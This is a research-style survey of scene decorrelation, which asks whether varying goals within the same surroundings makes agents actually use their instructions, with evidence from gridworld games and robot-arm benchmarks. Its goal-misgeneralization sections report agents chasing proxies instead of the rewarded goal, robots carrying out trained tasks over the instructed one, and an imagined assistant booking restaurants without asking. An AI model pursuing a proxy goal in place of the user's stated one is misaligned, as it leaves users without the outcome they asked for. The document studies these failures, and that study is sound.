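# Whether scene decorrelation scales to open-ended goals in language-model agents

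## What is scene decorrelation, and when does an agent need its goal input?

Scene decorrelation means designing training data so that an agent's surroundings do not predict its goal, usually by pairing the same surroundings with several goals. The purpose is to make the agent depend on its instruction. Designers use the method in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into square cells, and in robotics, where the surroundings are usually called the "scene".

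Such an agent receives a goal input and context. The goal input states what the agent should achieve, for example "go to the red ball" or "book the cheaper flight". The context is everything else the agent sees. For a robot, that means camera images and the position of its own arm. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, and its context is files, web pages, tool outputs and the history of its own actions. In the gridworld platform *BabyAI* (2018), the agent receives two things at every step. The view of the 7×7 cells in front of it is context, and a short sentence is the goal input.

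An agent can sometimes solve a task without reading its instruction. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes two BabyAI levels that both supply an instruction but differ in whether the agent needs it. In GoToRedBall, the task is always to reach a red ball among distracting objects, so an agent can solve the level from vision alone. In GoToLocal, the colour and type of the target vary, so the agent has to parse the instruction.

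A redundant goal input is harder to notice when the goals vary. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most robot datasets come from operators who repeat one task in one fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is nearly always "open the cabinet". Such a dataset may hold hundreds of different instructions, each still predictable from the picture. A learner can then fit the data with a context shortcut, a learned rule that picks actions from the context without using the goal input.

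Text-based agents can take the same two routes. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, use the example of an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, where the recorded next action is to put the book on the shelf. A model can predict that action by checking the task description or by continuing a familiar sequence of moves. Either route lowers the training loss, and they lead to different actions only when a user wants the book on the desk.

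Complete decorrelation removes the shortcut by making goal and context statistically independent in the training data, so knowing the context doesn't change the probability of any goal. Partial decorrelation weakens the link without removing it. One can gauge the strength of the link in a given dataset by training a goal-blind policy, a rule for choosing actions that never receives the goal as input. Its success rate shows how well a policy can do from context alone. Lian and colleagues built one by masking the instruction during training, and on 24 simulated tabletop tasks it performed nearly as well as a policy that received every input.

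For an agent to need its goal input, the goals have to vary within a context. Independence between goal and scene doesn't guarantee this. In GoToRedBall, the goal never changes, so it is trivially independent of the scene, but the agent still has no use for it.

### The bound on what a goal can add

Information theory makes this exact. Let G stand for the goal, C for the context and A for the action recorded in the training data. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a choice among four equally likely options carries two. The conditional entropy H(G|C) is the uncertainty that remains about the goal once the context is known:

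H(G|C) = − Σ p(c) Σ p(g|c) log₂ p(g|c)

The inner sum runs over goals and gives the uncertainty within one context. The outer sum averages that figure over all contexts.

The quantity of interest is the conditional mutual information I(A;G|C), the number of bits that the goal adds about the right action once the context is known. By definition it is a difference between two uncertainties about the action:

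I(A;G|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|G,C)

H(A|C) is the uncertainty for an observer who sees only the context, and H(A|G,C) is the uncertainty for an observer who sees the goal too. Now take the joint uncertainty about goal and action, given the context. One can count it by resolving the goal first and then the action, or the other way round, and the total is the same:

H(G|C) + H(A|G,C) = H(A|C) + H(G|A,C)

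Moving terms across gives a second expression for the same information, and with it the bound:

I(A;G|C) = H(G|C) − H(G|A,C) ≤ H(G|C)

The new term, H(G|A,C), is the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing both the context and the action that followed. Goals here are distinct alternatives, so this term cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. This means that the information the goal adds about the action, once the context is known, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the goal given that context. Lian and colleagues state the bound in this form for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that map camera images and a text instruction to movements.

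These bits can also be read as training loss. In imitation learning, the agent's loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. The lowest average loss is H(A|G,C) for a policy that sees everything and H(A|C) for a goal-blind policy, so the gap between them is I(A;G|C). In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show that if H(G|C) is at most some small number ε, the best goal-blind policy has a loss at most ε above the best possible. They add that this policy is also simpler, and conclude that training will tend to produce it. The ε bound is proven, but the conclusion about training needs a further assumption about which solutions neural networks tend to learn.

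The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from reward instead of recorded actions. If the context determines the goal, then for any policy that uses the goal input, there is another that ignores it, infers the goal from the context, and earns the same reward.

### Four scenes and four goals

A small gridworld shows the sizes involved. It has four rooms, which the agent can tell apart by wall colour. The agent starts in the centre of a room, with a ball, a key, a box and a lamp around it, one in each direction. The arrangement differs from room to room. There is one possible goal per object, and every goal is feasible in every room. Within a room, each goal calls for a different first move.

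Suppose first that the designer gives each room its own fixed goal, such as the ball in the red room and the key in the blue room. The four goals are equally common across the dataset, so H(G), the uncertainty about the goal before the agent looks around, is 2 bits. H(G|C) is 0 bits because the wall colour determines the goal. A goal-blind policy memorises one direction per room and succeeds every time.

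At the other extreme, the designer makes each of the four goals equally likely in every room. H(G|C) then equals H(G), which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and decorrelation is complete. The best goal-blind policy can only guess, so it succeeds 25% of the time.

In between, each room might have a favourite goal that comes up 90% of the time, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other three. Each of the rare goals has a probability of 1/30, and the uncertainty is

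H(G|C) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.14 + 0.49 ≈ 0.63 bits

A goal-blind policy that always heads for the favourite still succeeds 90% of the time.

| Goals within each room | Uncertainty left about the goal | Best goal-blind success |
|---|---|---|
| One goal only | 0 bits | 100% |
| Favourite at 99%, rest spread evenly | about 0.10 bits | 99% |
| Favourite at 90%, rest spread evenly | about 0.63 bits | 90% |
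| Four equally likely goals | 2 bits | 25% |

Letting one episode in ten depart from the favourite goal lowers the goal-blind success rate by only ten points, but yields nearly a third of the information that complete decorrelation would. A designer who watches only the success rate may therefore conclude that the data still can't teach a policy to use its goal, even though using the goal already lowers the training loss.

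Readers also can't tell from a success rate of 90% that the goal-blind policy fails on every episode with a rare goal. If testers drew all four goals equally often, this policy would succeed 25% of the time, as would the goal-blind policies in the other rows.

The 90% figure assumes a policy that always pursues the likeliest goal. A policy that faithfully imitates its data sometimes pursues the others too. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) express what a robot policy learns without language as an average of the goal-specific behaviours, each weighted by the probability of that goal in the scene. In the gridworld, such a policy ignores the instruction and heads for the favourite object in 90% of episodes and for each other object in about 3%, so its choice matches the goal about 81% of the time.

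### Varied goals with the same action

I(A;G|C) can fall far below the bound. Suppose the gridworld agent instead starts in a corridor with a single exit, and all four objects lie beyond it. The goals are still equally likely, so H(G|C) is 2 bits, but the right first move is "forward" whatever the goal. Observing that move gives no information about the goal, so H(G|A,C) is also 2 bits and I(A;G|C) is zero. If two objects lay to the left and two to the right, the first move would reveal one bit about the goal, which is also how much the agent would gain by reading its instruction at that point.

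So the same context has to come with different goals that call for different actions. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, a method for adding new instructions to existing robot recordings, turn this into a second bound, this time from below. They summarise each stretch of action by a simple command M, such as "turn left". Since M follows from the action, it cannot carry more information about the goal than the action does, and so

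I(A;G|C) ≥ H(M|C) − H(M|G,C)

The right-hand side is large when the recordings branch in many directions from one context and the instruction determines which branch to take. In the corridor, H(M|C) is zero, and more varied instructions would not raise it. Glossop and colleagues assume that more of this information improves instruction-following, and they call the link between the formula and their method heuristic.

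The goal input also becomes less informative over time, because the context includes the agent's own history. Once an agent has taken three steps towards the key, its history in effect reveals its goal. From then on H(G|C) is close to zero, even if the designer completely decorrelated the room at the start. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*. They define a committed region as the set of states in which the demonstrations leave no doubt about the instruction. If any policy is changed so that, in this region, it receives the instruction implied by the state instead of the one it was given, the new policy ignores the given instruction there but has the same imitation loss. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because the result depends on which combinations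 of state and instruction occur in the data, not how many examples there are.

Data that make those states ambiguous again do help. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose recording the same state twice, each time with a different instruction and the different action it requires. This is scene decorrelation at the level of a single step. In the gridworld, it would mean episodes in which the goal changes from the key to the lamp when the agent is halfway to the key.

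### What the bound leaves open

When H(G|C) is near zero, the training data give an agent almost no incentive to use its goal. The proposition of Li and colleagues implies that a policy that uses the goal and one that ignores it reach the same loss, so the data do not favour either. Which policy emerges depends on where the model started and on what is easiest for it to learn in training. This supports a weaker claim than that of Lian and colleagues, who write that the vanishing information theoretically prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already conveys.

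The starting point matters a great deal for language models because pretraining has already shaped their behavior. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 1,030 good responses, with an empty string in place of each instruction. This training cannot teach a model which response belongs to which instruction, yet the resulting models followed instructions. In head-to-head comparisons, they beat conventionally instruction-tuned counterparts about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. For one of the two, Llama-2-7B, the figure before fine-tuning was 2.4%. Pretraining had probably already taught the models to match responses to instructions. Even before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction in about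 80% of cases.

This is good evidence that a lack of pressure need not erase an ability, but it is weaker evidence about agents. Hewitt and colleagues gave their models no context from which to predict the response, so the models had no shortcut to learn and nothing competed with the instruction at test time. An agent that has seen ten thousand red rooms with the ball as the goal could have learned such a shortcut. Results vary widely among robot policies. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on alternative instructions in familiar scenes, one model touched the object named in the instruction in 70.9% of trials and another in 6.8%, though both had versions fine-tuned for the same benchmark.

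### Removal and swap tests

The data alone do not determine what an agent has learned, so experimenters have to test it. In a removal test, the experimenter deletes or blanks the goal input and checks whether the agent behaves as before. Fang and colleagues give the robot an empty instruction. Liu and colleagues replace a language agent's task description with "xxxx" and allow the agent to ask what the task is. An agent's earlier reasoning often restates the task, so Liu and colleagues remove that reasoning from the history and keep only the actions and the environment's responses.

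In a swap test, the experimenter keeps the context fixed, substitutes a different feasible goal, and checks whether the action changes as it should. The new goal must be feasible because failure at an impossible goal is weak evidence about whether the agent read it. It must also call for a different action, since otherwise no change is the correct response. Liu and colleagues therefore replay the environment to confirm that the replacement task can be completed from the state in question, and they verify that the originally recorded action would be wrong for it. Fang and colleagues separately measure how often the robot follows the new instruction and how often it carries out the task it learned in that scene. This distinguishes a robot that repeats the learned task from one that is merely clumsy, which scores low on both measures.

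The swap test is better than the removal test at showing whether an agent uses its goal input. In the gridworld with 90% favourites, a goal-blind agent can be compared with one that follows its instruction perfectly and heads for the room's usual goal when it has none. If the instruction is removed, both agents head for the favourite and an observer cannot tell them apart. If it is swapped for one of the rare goals, the goal-blind agent fails every time and the other succeeds every time. An agent that continues without a goal may therefore be making a sensible guess, though for some tasks it would be better to ask. It is always an error to continue with the old goal after the user has stated a new one.

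Blanking the input can also mislead in the opposite direction. An agent that has never met an empty instruction may freeze because the input is unfamiliar, which does not show that it relied on the instruction before. Training a goal-blind policy without instructions from the start avoids this problem, but it measures how much the context in the dataset reveals about the goal, and the resulting policy may behave quite differently from the agent that someone intends to deploy.

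The agent's action must also be correct for the goal, not just change with it. An agent that goes to the key when told to fetch the ball, and to the ball when told to fetch the key, responds to its goal input as strongly as a correct agent does. The mutual information between its actions and goals, computed from its own behaviour, would be just as high.

This was simple to set up in the gridworld because the designer could write down the whole problem. Four rooms and four goals make sixteen pairs, so the designer can check that each is feasible, give each the same number of episodes, and compute H(G|C) from a table of counts. A language-model agent's goals are free-form text, with no complete list. Its contexts have no fixed size and seldom repeat exactly. Many contexts, such as a folder of tax receipts, a failing test, or a half-written reply to a landlord, exist only because of what the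 user wants. It is an open question whether and how the recipe can be applied when nobody can list the goals or the contexts, and when most goals would make no sense in a given context.

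## How much decorrelation was enough in gridworlds and simple games?

In small simulated games, designers have rarely needed complete decorrelation. When researchers varied the share of training levels that broke the link between the intended goal and a misleading cue, 1% to 10% was generally enough for the agent to learn that goal. The share needed depended on the game, the cue, and how the designer chose the levels.

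Most of this evidence comes from research on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

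A program generated 100,000 training levels, enough to stop the agent from memorising a route. But the coin was next to the right-hand wall in all of them, so the agent could not learn whether it was supposed to reach the coin or the wall, however much the obstacles varied.

The agent in CoinRun sees only the screen and receives no instruction to get the coin. The experiment therefore separates a reward (touching the coin) from a proxy (reaching the right-hand end), and does not test whether an agent follows an instruction. It resembles scene decorrelation because the rest of the level predicts where the coin will be, so an agent can succeed without looking at the coin, much as a goal-blind policy succeeds without an instruction. An agent that had to read "get the coin" would also need to connect the words to the object, and CoinRun does not show how much data that would take.

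Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels. They counted failures of skill, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, where it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels, the smallest share they tried above zero, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

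With a 2% dose, an agent that always runs to the right and ignores the coin still collects at least 98% of a perfect agent's reward. Surprisingly, this small difference changed what the agent learned, but the result fits the entropy calculation for the four-room gridworld, where rare exceptions supplied a disproportionate share of the information.

Training with the coin always at the end of the level seems to have already given the agent a weak attraction to coins. Even a policy that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such a policy would hit an invisible coin. The agent trained only on those levels missed the coin less often than this baseline. Decorrelating 2% of levels may therefore have strengthened an existing attraction instead of creating one.

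*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that had memory, but did not find the same initial tendency to seek the coin. When the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, the agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. A modest change to the training levels was still enough to fix this.

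### How often the coin moves, and how far

Shah and colleagues placed the coin uniformly at random within a stretch that ended at the right-hand edge of the level, and varied the length of this stretch between agents. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

Here the coin was moved only a short distance, but in many levels. At least two-thirds of the training levels had the coin short of the far end, compared with one in fifty for the 2% agent of Langosco and colleagues. In CoinRun, moving the coin far in a few levels or slightly in many could teach the agent to go for it.

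Small changes to the goal's position helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

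One possible explanation is that an agent loses less reward by following the shortcut in the maze. A mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around will find nearby cheese after a short detour. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps over the coin and stops at the wall gets nothing. If this is right, the effect of decorrelation depends less on how often the cue and the goal are in different places than on how much reward the agent loses when they are.

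Shah and colleagues found a similar result in another experiment, Monster Gridworld. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are worth collecting then. Agents trained on 25-step episodes and then run for 200 steps kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

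The short episodes contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, since the agent received rewards for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields did well enough in 25 steps that training did little to correct the preference. Episodes of 100 steps included stretches without monsters, when preferring shields reduced the agent's reward. Agents trained on these episodes behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

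### Why rare levels can fail to matter

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the proxy can do badly at the true goal. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the true goal.

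Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy in every level loses no reward in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the best possible policy, say within ε of the best average reward. If α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the proxy is close enough to the optimum for training to stop there.

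For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and training tolerates a 2% shortfall in average reward, the average reward cannot rule out the proxy. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible in this case, but not that it will happen. A learner may happen to be biased toward the true goal, which may be why 2% worked so well in CoinRun.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training objective. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead minimises regret on whichever mix is worst for the policy, where regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy gets. When the agent can see the whole level, the ideal policy has zero regret everywhere, so any policy within ε of the ideal has an average regret of at most ε on every mix, including one made up only of distinguishing levels, however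 rare they were in the original data.

### How minimax regret training finds and replays levels

Nobody can compute the worst mix exactly, so practical methods approximate it with a store of difficult levels. One of them, robust prioritized level replay, alternates between two steps:

1. The program draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, runs the current policy on them without training, and estimates its regret in each. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in the store.
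2. The program draws levels from the store, trains the policy on them, and updates their regret estimates.

If the mouse runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, its regret in that level is high, so the program keeps the level and trains the mouse on it repeatedly. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret falls and other levels replace that one. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what the proxy is or which levels expose it.

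A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used for training and estimates the policy's regret in the edited versions. One useful level can then produce many similar ones.

Both methods require a value for the best achievable reward in each level. The usual estimate is the highest reward the agent has obtained there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the exact value with a maze-solving algorithm, which is rarely possible outside such simple environments.

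They tested the methods in three kinds of maze, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training mix. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random from this mix, needed the following shares to avoid goal misgeneralization:

| Maze | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | about 10% |
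| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

The tenfold spread suggests that the 2% figure from CoinRun does not apply generally. The amount of training also matters, since the mouse in the dish maze coped with slightly rarer distinguishing levels when it was trained for substantially longer.

Regret-based methods usually needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked below that. ACCEL with the exact regret calculation was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The weaker methods failed at higher shares, because a program cannot replay a level it has never sampled. When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits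 could create them.

The method also depends on a good estimate of regret. With the usual estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests maze. Training levels there mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent rarely gets a high reward by chance when there are few chests, so the highest recorded reward is too low, and so is the estimated regret. ACCEL then passes over the distinguishing levels, which matter most.

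### Which cue the agent follows

Some cues are easier to learn than others, and it is hard to predict which. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency. Agents were trained to find an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then put in mazes with two other objects. Their choices generally depended more on shape than on colour. Both studies used the same broad type of image-processing network and the same learning algorithm, so the difference probably comes from details such as the particular shapes and colours. A designer who knows how much decorrelation is enough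 for one pair of cues therefore has little basis for assuming that the same amount will be enough for another.

The order of training can also matter. Brown and Young trained some agents on one object and then on a second. The agents remained somewhat attracted to features of the first object even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on black crosses and then on red crosses can keep relying on shape, so it may learn little about colour.

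Decorrelated levels may therefore work less well once an agent has learned a shortcut. Brown and Young did not test this, because they kept the goal object and any distractor fixed within each stage of training and so never varied how reliably a cue predicted the goal. The order of the stages also seems to have had only a modest effect in their data, since a model that ignored it predicted the agents' preferences nearly as well as their full model. They trained each agent only once, which makes individual comparisons less certain.

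Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which only some goals could be specified to the agent explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Dorn and colleagues tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. If they are right, parts of the context can act as a hidden goal input, and an agent with a good average success rate may still reliably do the wrong thing in particular surroundings.

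Shah and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which the cue is another player. An agent in a three-dimensional game has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, a partner often visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its negative rewards. The agent's developers have suggested training it with a wider range of partners, which would be scene decorrelation because the partner's path would no longer predict the goal.

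### The conditions that made this work

The designers of these experiments controlled the level generator. To decorrelate CoinRun, they only had to change where the program placed the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote one generator for distinguishing levels and another for the rest, so they could mix the two in any proportion. Their regret-based methods also needed this control, because the program must be able to sample, edit and replay levels at will.

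The relevant factors were also few and known: the position of a coin or a piece of cheese, the ratio of keys to chests, or the colour and shape of an object. Brown and Young used only 24 objects in their tests, which make 276 pairs, so they could put each agent in a maze with every pair. Minimax regret training somewhat relaxes the need to know the factors, because the designer does not have to identify the proxy. But the set of possible levels must still include some in which the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour.

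Outside such games, it is much harder to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues consider this a core difficulty of relying on diverse training data, and point out that designers often miss the relevant variation even in image classification. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. The user always met friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants instead of asking where the user would like to meet. To prevent this, its designers would have had to think of varying where the user met friends, even though that had never changed.

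Finally, a program could compute the correct reward for every combination of level and goal. The game registers whether the agent has touched the coin, wherever the coin is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal in distinguishing levels, and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in just these unusual cases. Such errors could be particularly harmful to a regret-based method, which estimates regret from the same reward. A level that wrongly rewards undesirable behaviour can look like one in which the agent still has much to learn, so the method will keep training the agent on it.

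## What happened when robotics paired one scene with many instructions?

Pairing one scene with many instructions taught robots to use the instruction in that scene. They did not reliably do so in other scenes or with instructions they had not practised. Attempts to add the missing instructions worked better with a few tasks than with many.

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that researchers often use to train and test VLAs. Its four main suites contain ten tasks each. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, most scenes come with only one task. In the Goal suite, the tasks share one arrangement of objects, so the same picture can come with an instruction to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. Comparing the Goal suite with the others is therefore a natural experiment on scene decorrelation.

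### Robots without an instruction

Lian and colleagues trained one policy on all four suites while masking the instruction throughout. It succeeded in 90.2% of trials on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long. A policy that received instructions scored 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% on those suites. On Goal, the policy without instructions succeeded in only 9.8% of trials, compared with 97.4% for the policy that received them.

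With ten equally common tasks in one scene, guessing should succeed about 10% of the time, and the goal-blind policy did almost exactly that well. It had no way to tell which task it had. The Goal tasks were no harder to carry out, since the policy with instructions did about as well on them as on the other tasks.

Lian and colleagues got a different result on RoboCasa, a set of 24 tabletop tasks. Their goal-blind policy averaged 44.6%, close to the 47.8% for the policy given instructions, but the difference varied by task. On six tasks that involve closing a drawer, cabinet or microwave, the goal-blind policy did slightly better, at 54.0% against 50.3%. On four tasks that involve moving an object off a plate, it did much worse, at 42.0% against 58.5%. The instruction therefore seems to have helped with some tasks, despite its small effect on the average.

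Lian and colleagues also tried two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these figures comparable, but the first is about 60% higher. The loss measures errors in predicted movement, so the gap does not give the number of bits the instruction adds, but it does suggest that the shortcut was weaker in these more varied recordings than in RoboCasa.

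Fang and colleagues took three existing models that had been trained on LIBERO with instructions, and removed the instructions only at test time. The models were OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion parameters), π0 and π0.5 (about 3 billion each). When given instructions, all three succeeded in at least 85% of trials on every suite.

| Policy, running without instructions | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
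| Trained without instructions (Lian and colleagues) | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed at test time (Fang and colleagues) | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5, instruction removed at test time | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0, instruction removed at test time | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

Only the first row measures how much the scenes reveal about the tasks. The other rows also reflect how each finished model reacts to a blank instruction, so π0's low scores could mean either that it relied on its instructions or that the blank one disrupted it.

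OpenVLA-OFT is the most informative case because a single copy of the model was trained on all four suites. With instructions, it succeeded in 97.9% of trials on Goal, so it must have used them to choose among the ten tasks. On Object, it did equally well with and without instructions. Training on Goal's ambiguous scene led the model to use instructions there but did not make it depend on them elsewhere.

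### New instructions in familiar scenes

A robot that succeeds without an instruction might still obey one that asks for something else. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to find out. It keeps the LIBERO layouts and assigns new tasks that are feasible in them, a swap test on a larger scale. The four suites are:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that involve objects previously in the background.
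- CF-Object has 10 tasks that ask for a different object from the one in the training task.
- CF-Long has 10 tasks with several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that did not appear when the model was fine-tuned.

The benchmark measures a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the right object, and a success rate, the share in which the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues compute each rate twice, once for the task in the instruction (the "faithful" rate) and once for the task the robot originally learned in that scene (the "biased" rate). They ran 50 trials per task.

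| Model | Faithful grounding | Biased grounding | Faithful success | Biased success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

These are averages over the four suites. The two grounding rates can add up to more than 100% in a suite because a robot may touch both objects in one trial.

All three models carried out the training task far more often than the one in the instruction. The results for π0 also show why removing the instruction can be a misleading test, since a model can need an instruction to perform well without following it. Without an instruction, π0's success on LIBERO's Object suite fell from 98.8% to 26.8%, which looks like strong dependence on language. But on CF-Object, it touched the named object in only 6.0% of trials and the object from the training task in 59.4%.

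A low faithful success rate might mean that the robot had never learned to handle the new object. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the training task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes and left the instructions unchanged. Average grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and average success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. π0.5 went from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robots could therefore do many of these tasks but had been drawn to the familiar object. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer objects in the scene, because a robot that ignores the instruction is then more likely to pick the right one.

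The same thing happened on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical cups, the main task was to pick up the middle one. The robot still went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to take the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right one. It did much better in a scene with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, where the main task was to pick up the Coke. It reached for the Sprite in all 10 trials when told to take it, and for the Fanta in 9 of 10.

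Habits from training also affected the order and length of a task. A robot that had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana often added the banana when told to move only the apple. By then its context included its own earlier actions, and in training the banana had always followed the apple.

Research on driving has found a similar pattern. *Language2Drive* (2026) tests whether VLAs that control a car can carry out opposed instructions. A model often carried out one instruction but not its opposite, and some opposed instructions produced only small differences in the car's path. One possible explanation given in the paper is that each training scene came with a single expert route and an instruction describing it. But the paper notes that uneven success cannot identify the cause, and recommends instruction ablations and controlled comparisons of training data.

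### Practised instructions and new ones

A model that chooses correctly among ten practised instructions may still not understand their parts. Hou and Zhao (2026) tested this in *LangGap* by writing new instructions for LIBERO layouts. They changed the object to move, the place to put it, the description that distinguishes two similar objects, or the action on a drawer. After checking in the simulator that the robot could reach and grasp everything involved, they had 59 new tasks in addition to 40 official ones.

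π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the official tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It did best when the change involved a drawer (31.7%) or the object to move (29.3%), and reached 11.0% with new spatial descriptions. When the instruction named a new destination, it failed in all 260 trials. For example, it never put a bowl on the stove in a scene where it had learned to put it on the plate.

The Goal suite is the most important comparison because π0.5 had practised ten instructions in its one scene. It succeeded in 97.0% of trials on those ten but only 30.0% on nine new ones. In the Object suite, where the scenes had mostly come with a single task, it scored 37.7% on new instructions. The comparison is rough because the new tasks in the two suites are not equally difficult, but it gives no evidence that practising many instructions in one scene helped with new ones. The choice of tasks also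 matters, since Fang and colleagues found only 5.8% success for π0.5 on their own object changes.

A model can score well on the Goal suite by treating each instruction as a label for one of ten memorised routines. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for a related failure, in which robots complete a task but do not follow instructions about how to perform it. Training data may teach models to use language mainly to identify the task. The evidence is indirect. The models' attention to corrections varied, but their actions failed to reflect the corrections at any level of attention.

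If this is right, scene decorrelation can make an agent depend on its goal input without making it understand new goals. The information-theoretic argument holds equally well whether the agent treats ten instructions as labels for ten routines or as sentences with meaningful parts.

### The instruction inside the model

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, examined the internal activations of five VLAs and found that the models retain information about the instruction between input and action. They gave the robots correct, empty and altered prompts, including negated ones and ones that named the wrong object. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the category of prompt from a model's activations. It was over 99% accurate in the late layers of every model.

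Recognising that a prompt is negated or empty is easier than recognising which goal it states, so the probe alone does not show that the models represented their goals. Grant and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they left out the instruction and edited the activations at the positions where it would normally be. In four of the five models, these edits restored the robot's choice of goal, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. These four models therefore had an internal representation of the goal that could control behaviour.

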